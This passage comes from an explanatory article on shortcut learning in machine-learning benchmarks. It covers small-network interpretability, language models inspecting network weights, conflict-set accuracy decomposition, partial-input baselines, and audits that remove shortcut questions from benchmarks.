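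The third model has 16 activations and 432 parameters, and takes ten numbers as input. ARC cannot yet efficiently predict its 95.3% accuracy from the weights, but understands some of the neurons. One approximately stores the largest number before the latest, and another records how much the latest number raised the maximum. Others compute the maximum with one recent number left out. Using the same idea, ARC built a model that scores 99%, but it needs 22 neurons instead of 16. Eleven of the trained model's neurons remain largely unexplained.

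Other researchers have since described more of this model, mostly by observing its behaviour. One found that removing almost any neuron greatly reduced the model's accuracy, so ablation alone doesn't show which parts are important. When the same researcher set all the inputs except the largest two to zero, accuracy rose to 100%. The errors seem to come from interference by the other eight numbers, so it would be useful to test lists where those numbers are close to the largest two.

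For most of the models in this section, inspection or a hand-built version gives some evidence about capacity.

| Model | Underpowered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 17 | No | Suitable weights exist. |
| Repeated letters | Unknown | Nobody has found the lowest possible loss. |
| Casper's transformer | Probably not | A similar hand-built transformer is perfect. |
| Sorting | No | Other models of the same kind sort longer lists. |
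| AlgZoo, 10 parameters | No | A hand-built version is perfect. |
| AlgZoo, 32 parameters | Not enough to explain its errors | A hand-built version scores 99.99%. |
| AlgZoo, 432 parameters | Unknown | The best hand-built version has more neurons. |

No model in the table has been proven to lack capacity, so small size is not enough to explain a model's errors, even when it has only 32 parameters.

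### AI models as inspectors

Large language models can now do some of this inspection. In November 2026, Varam, Aminosharieh Najafi and Atienza gave small networks that classify recordings of brain or heart activity to Claude Opus 5.5, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (*Mixed Signals*, 2026).

In one experiment, researchers planted faults in a brain-activity network with 2,730 weights. Claude and DeepSeek almost completely repaired the faults that were visible in the weights, such as a filter 20 times too large, without running the network. Other faults, such as swapping the two outputs, left the weights looking normal, and no model could repair these from the weights alone. When the models could measure the accuracy of their changes up to 30 times, Claude fully restored the network's accuracy and DeepSeek nearly did, but usually without identifying the actual fault or understanding why their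 changes worked.

Another experiment planted a shortcut in the training data of a network that analyses recordings of heart activity. A recording artefact, such as electrical hum, appeared in 98% of the recordings from patients with a heart attack and 2% of the others. It appeared in a random half of the recordings from a simulated second hospital. The language models were told only that the network did worse at the second hospital and that it should use only signals from the heart. They could examine practice recordings, 500 of which were labelled, and run the network up to 30 times.

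Claude and GLM identified all three artefacts the researchers tried, and DeepSeek identified two. None of them reported an artefact in a control case that had none. They then edited the network's weights to remove the shortcut. Adding or removing the artefact changed 75% to 91% of the network's heart-attack predictions before the edits, and at most 2% after Claude's edits.

Standard retraining methods did slightly better, although some require knowing the cause first. Each case had only one run per language model. The same architecture performed well when trained on data without the artefacts, so the networks relied on them because of the data, not because they lacked capacity.

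The language models were much worse at working out a network's task from its weights. Varam and colleagues asked them to choose among six possible tasks, so chance was 17%. Given all the weights and the electrode names, Claude was right 22% of the time, GLM 33% and DeepSeek 0%. GLM did almost as well, at 29%, on control networks that had not learned any real task. Claude usually identified the dataset from details such as the electrode layout and picked the task that dataset is best known for.

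Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a similar pattern with image classifiers of about 125,000 parameters. Claude Opus 5.5 received the weights as text and could not run code. It was good at local calculations, such as working out from stored averages that one network had trained for only about three steps.

It also correctly identified CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, with about 90% confidence. But it gave the same answer for three networks with the same input size and number of outputs that were trained on photos of fast food. It labeled a satellite-image network with 99.57% accuracy as an animal classifier, and labeled that network's output for trees as "frog".

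Ahmed rearranged the outputs of a CIFAR-10 network to find out where the class names came from. Claude still grouped the four vehicle outputs together, but described them as animals because it assumed the usual order. All nine of its interpretations of class pairs were wrong.

Claude was also using a shortcut, inferring the dataset from the size of the network's inputs and outputs, which often reveals a famous dataset. The rearranged network was a conflict set for that shortcut. Ahmed ran most of the tests only once, and tracing 125,000 weights without a calculator may be impossible for any reader. In a report that Ahmed discusses, Takehi and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra could use a small network's weights to name the game it played, but their prompt also explained what each input represented.

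## Reading scores on toy benchmarks

A toy benchmark tests one ability on simple, often artificial data, and is usually scored with a single accuracy figure. As with larger benchmarks, that figure cannot show which rule a model learned, because rules that fail on different inputs can produce the same number of errors.

### Splitting the accuracy

Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer on a share s of the test items. The remaining items are its conflict set. If a model's accuracy is a where the shortcut is right and c on the conflict set, then

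accuracy = s × a + (1 − s) × c.

With s = 0.9, three very different models all score 90%.

| Model | Where the shortcut is right | Conflict set | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the shortcut | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Right 90% of the time everywhere | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Perfect on the conflict set | 88.9% | 100% | 90% |

A score of 90% is therefore compatible with any accuracy on the conflict set. A model that scores 95% overall must get at least half of the conflict set right, and one that scores 99% must get at least nine-tenths right.

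*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examines benchmarks in which a model must find where an AI agent's work went wrong. On one of them, AFTraj, a simple word-based classifier that looked at one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1, which read each run from the start. Each correctly located 82 of 163 errors.

| Kind of error | Number | Located by the one-turn classifier | Located by GPT-4.1 |
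|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 108 | 71 | 52 |
| Natural | 55 | 11 | 30 |
| All | 163 | 82 | 82 |

The classifier cannot compare a turn with earlier ones, so it has to rely on wording that signals an error. It ties with GPT-4.1 only because two-thirds of the errors are planted. Task type may explain part of the difference between its results on planted and natural errors, since all the coding errors were planted and most of the natural errors came from other tasks.

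The metric can also hide a shortcut. On another benchmark, Aegis, blaming every agent in a conversation scored 49.2% on a metric that gives partial credit, against 50.0% for GPT-4.1. When Xu and Gao counted only exactly correct answers, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

### Rescaling against the best known shortcut

Researchers often rescale accuracy so that chance level becomes 0 and a perfect score becomes 1. A stricter version replaces chance with b, the accuracy of the best known shortcut:

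rescaled score = (accuracy − b) / (1 − b).

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reports that a classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 67.0% on SNLI, an older inference dataset similar to MNLI. DIIN, a leading model of the time, saw both the premise and the hypothesis and scored 86.5%. On a scale from 0 at the baseline to 1 at perfect accuracy, DIIN scores 0.80 when the baseline is chance but only 0.59 when it is the hypothesis-only classifier.

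DIIN scored 93.4% on the items the classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. Weighting these by 0.67 and 0.33 gives back the overall 86.5%, apart from rounding. The rescaled score of 0.59 is lower than the 0.727 on the conflict set, and the decomposition explains why. Substituting it into the formula, with b = s, gives

rescaled score = c − (1 − a) × s / (1 − s).

The rescaled score equals conflict-set accuracy only if the model gets every item right that the shortcut does. Otherwise it is lower. With s = 0.9, a model that uses only the shortcut and a model that is right on 90% of items both inside and outside the conflict set each score 0, although their conflict-set accuracies are 0% and 90%. The rescaled score is only a lower bound on conflict-set accuracy, so it can't replace measuring that accuracy directly.

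A model's rescaled score, the fraction of the gap between a shortcut baseline and 100% that the model closes, also depends on which shortcuts people have found. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) trained a model that scored 88.3% on SNLI, while a version given only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised the second score to 74.6%. With this higher baseline, the full model's rescaled score falls from 0.61 to 0.54, although the model hasn't changed. The noun helps because of coincidences in the data. For example, a premise ending in "camera" often describes someone smiling at the camera, so a hypothesis about crying is probably a contradiction.

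A rescaled score near zero doesn't prove that a model relies on the shortcut. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced inference problems that people wrote to fool existing models. In the second of its three rounds, RoBERTa scored 43.3% and a hypothesis-only version scored 42.6%, which gives a rescaled score of 0.01. But with the same training data, RoBERTa scored about 86% on MNLI, while the hypothesis-only version scored at most 55%. So RoBERTa could use the premise, but the new problems were too hard for it.

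### Baselines that see part of the input

A hypothesis-only classifier is a partial-input baseline, a model that sees too little of the input to do the intended task. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) tested one on ten inference datasets, and it beat the majority baseline on six. On one of those six, it scored 86.6%, compared with 65.4% for the majority baseline and 80.6% for the best published model that used both sentences.

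Gururangan and colleagues traced the cues in SNLI to how crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses. "Sleeping" suggests contradiction because it contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" also suggests contradiction, probably because many of the photos behind the premises show dogs. The workers' instructions used the words "animals" and "outdoors" in an example of entailment, and both became signs of entailment in the dataset.

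The cues remain when a language model replaces the crowdworkers. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a BERT classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on problems written by GPT-4.

A partial-input baseline can also fail on a dataset that has a shortcut. Feng and colleagues added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, so that the two words together determined the answer but neither did alone, as in XOR. A model that sees both sentences can get every answer right by reading the code words, but they don't help a baseline that sees only one sentence.

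### Rebalancing the data and moving the cue

One way to weaken a shortcut is to rebalance the data so that the cue no longer predicts the answer. Brown and colleagues give the example of VQA v2, a dataset that pairs each question with two similar images that have different answers, so the question alone is less useful.

Deleting the easy items is less reliable because it can create new cues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailment examples. They recommend balancing cues across the answers instead.

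A conflict set, such as the misleading half of HANS, tests whether a particular model uses a particular shortcut. If a benchmark has almost no conflicting items, researchers have to make them. Xu and Gao did this for 311 runs of an agent playing text-based games. The benchmark's designers had planted one error in each run, and the way they planted it accidentally removed the agent's written reasoning from all later steps. Choosing the last step with any reasoning therefore found the error in 310 of the 311 runs.

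Four models fine-tuned on this benchmark scored between 99.7% and 100%, about 41 points above GPT-4.1. Xu and Gao then filled in plausible reasoning after each error, which moved the cue but left the error in place. The two fine-tuned models with 1.5 billion parameters lost 98 and 99 points, and the two with 8 billion lost 31 and 36. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had not been fine-tuned on the benchmark, lost 4 and 9 points.

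Before fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model lost only 4.5 points on the added text, so the text itself was not very confusing. The test shows that the fine-tuned models depended on where the reasoning stopped. But they rarely chose the new last step that contained reasoning, so the test doesn't show that they followed a rule of choosing the last such step. The smaller models also came from an older model family, so size may not be the only reason they did worse.

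### Varying the size of the model

Comparing models of different sizes is more informative if each model is also tested without the part of the input it is supposed to need. Brown and colleagues tested three sizes of LLaVA-OneVision, a model that answers questions about images and videos, with and without the visual input.

On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with images, using a larger language model without the images raised the score more than adding the images did. On VSI-Bench, which asks questions about videos of rooms, the scores without video stayed flat as the models grew, so the improvement came from using the video. Someone who saw only the normal MMMU scores could mistake greater background knowledge for better vision.

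### A toy task with an unplanned shortcut

Artificial tasks can have shortcuts that their designers miss. In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) reported finding this problem three times while studying how long networks take to learn a skill. One task reduced to copying a single token, and another, which used a lookup table, could be solved through repeating cycles.

The third task was addition. The input was a sequence of numbers from 0 to 63, and at some positions the next number was the sum of the previous K numbers, modulo 64. Dong wanted to know how much longer learning takes as K grows. If two neighbouring positions both follow the rule, then

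sₜ = sₜ₋₁ + sₜ₋₂ + … + sₜ₋ₖ

sₜ₋₁ = sₜ₋₂ + sₜ₋₃ + … + sₜ₋ₖ₋₁.

Subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging gives

sₜ = 2sₜ₋₁ − sₜ₋ₖ₋₁.

This shortcut uses only two earlier numbers, however large K is. For example, with K = 3 and the sequence 5, 9, 20, 34, where 34 is the sum of the first three, the next number is 9 + 20 + 34 = 63, and the shortcut also gives 2 × 34 − 5 = 63. If the fourth number is 40, which breaks the rule, the right answer is 9 + 20 + 40 = 69, or 5 modulo 64, but the shortcut gives 2 × 40 − 5 = 75, or 11 modulo 64.

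Every position in the main test's sequences followed the rule, so the test could not distinguish the shortcut from real addition. Dong therefore also tested positions where the previous number broke the rule. The table compares accuracy at these positions with accuracy where the shortcut works.

| K | Accuracy where the shortcut fails, relative to where it works | Training steps needed |
|---|---|---|
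| 2 | 0.94 | 300 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 1,738 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 1,175 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 938 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 962 |

With K = 2, the shortcut saves no work, and the network learned to add. From K = 3 onward it learned the shortcut, which is why training time stopped rising. Dong extrapolated from the networks that learned real addition and estimated that learning to add with K = 6 would have taken about 300,000 steps. Dong withdrew an earlier estimate of how much training time each additional number adds, because it was based on comparing a network that added with one that used the shortcut.

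Dong draws three rules for designing such tasks:

1. Look for algebraic identities that connect the answers at nearby positions.
2. Test the model where the shortcut and the intended rule disagree, and report both scores, not just the overall one.
3. Prefer tasks for which you can prove that no shortcut exists.

### Tasks with no shortcut

Dong's replacement task follows the third rule. The network receives random bits and must output the parity of K particular bits, meaning whether the number of 1s among them is odd or even. A model that uses all but one of these bits can achieve at most 50% accuracy, because the missing bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and changing it always changes the answer. The questions are far enough apart that the answer to one never appears among the bits needed for another, which prevents the kind of identity that spoiled the addition task.

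On fresh random data, a network can reliably score above 50% only if it uses all K bits. A score of 50% is harder to interpret, because a network that has found all but one of the bits does no better than one that has found none. Adding one bit to the task made learning take more than 11 times as long, so a network that could learn the task may appear unable to if training stops too soon.

### Failures that look like limits

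In Dong's addition task with K = 2, narrower networks took longer to learn: about 300 steps with a width of 256, 900 with a width of 96, and 2,000 with a width of 64. A researcher who stopped at 1,000 steps could wrongly conclude that the narrowest network was too small.

When a small model fails at a task, larger models with the same architecture may still learn it, so someone who tests only the small model might wrongly blame the architecture. Dong tested Pythia, a family of public transformer language models, on inferring how to label items from a few examples in the prompt. The model with 70 million parameters did not learn this in 143,000 training steps. The one with 160 million learned it after about 12,400 steps, and those with 410 million and 1 billion learned it after fewer than 4,000.

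Even the smallest model's failure doesn't prove that it lacked capacity. In other experiments, Dong trained it further to see whether it would learn to continue repeated passages. It learned this in none of the 12 runs where such passages made up 26% of the data or less, but in four of the five runs at 28%.

After long training on ordinary text, the same model could no longer learn the skill in any of six runs. When Dong reset the weights that determine what the model attends to, it learned the skill in all six, so it had enough capacity before the reset.

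Faulty benchmark tasks can lower scores. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), removing tasks that an audit had flagged as faulty or ambiguous raised average scores on all five benchmarks studied, including by about 13 points on the data-analysis benchmark DABstep.

### Removing shortcuts from existing benchmarks

Other recent audits removed questions from benchmarks and found that scores fell. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked three leading models questions about images without showing the images, then removed every question that any of them answered correctly. Brown and colleagues removed VSI-Bench questions whose answers were too predictable. For example, more than half of the benchmark's counting questions had the answer 2.

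| Benchmark | Questions removed | Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (college subjects) | 75% | GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 67.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 74% | GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 41.1 |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 77% | GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| VSI-Bench (videos of rooms) | 54% | LLaVA-Video-7B, fine-tuned | 57.1 | 48.7 |

The 46-point drop on MicroVQA may overstate how much of the score came from shortcuts, because a model may be able to answer some of the removed questions from the image as well as from the text. The remaining questions are also a conflict set for the models' text-based answers. A model that ignored the images and repeated those answers would score 0%, so GPT-5.1's 15.4% could include some use of the images, even though it is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Asadi and colleagues advise using the new scores only to compare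 the three models, whose order changed on two of the three benchmarks.

Brown and colleagues had better evidence that they had removed shortcuts, because they also tested their model without the video. After they removed questions to eliminate shortcuts, its score without video fell from 44.7 to 32.0. Its score with video fell less, so the gap between the two widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4.

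Training a model on 10,000 questions made from VSI-Bench's templates raised its score on the original benchmark by 20.4 points with video and 18.8 without, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the video.

A test that asks a model to guess without the image may miss some shortcuts. GPT-5.1 did worse when Asadi and colleagues told it the image was missing than when they left the image out without comment. When they didn't mention the missing image, the model often described an image that didn't exist and still chose the right answer.

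A text-only model with 3 billion parameters was fine-tuned on the questions from ReXVQA, a benchmark about chest X-rays. It outscored all the leading models it was compared with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model could not receive images, so its score cannot reflect any ability to read X-rays.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found a problem with the labels for the decisive step in failures from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Replaying the run could confirm the decisive step for only 11.1% of the failures. In most of the others, the label marked the point where the agent gave up, so choosing the last step every time was nearly always right. On the confirmed failures alone, rules based on position did little better than random guessing.

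### Whether shortcuts are the model's fault

Some researchers argue that a shortcut is a legitimate solution to the task as the benchmark poses it. Geirhos and colleagues say that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and that their network could not have inferred that solution from the pictures of stars and moons. Gururangan and colleagues note that the cues behind shortcuts don't make any single example wrong; the fault lies in how the designers chose the examples.

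A model given only part of the input can also succeed through real skill. Poliak and colleagues accept that using world knowledge to judge a hypothesis may be a legitimate part of understanding language. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models only the answer choices from multiple-choice tests. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions where guessing gives about 25%.

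The models' written reasoning suggested that they often recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. When they tried the last of these on ARC, their guess matched the real question 83% of the time if their answer was right and 9% of the time if it was wrong. This evidence is only suggestive, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model chose its answer.

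Some of the strategies were shallow. One question was about demonstrating a reaction that gives off heat, and the choices were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer found the answer.

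The objection is strongest when the shortcut and the intended rule give the same answers on all the training data, as in the fake-news collection. It is weaker for a task like Dong's addition, where the designer can state the exact function and check the model's answers against it on any input. In both cases the benchmark needs fixing, and until then a high score is not evidence that the model has the intended ability.
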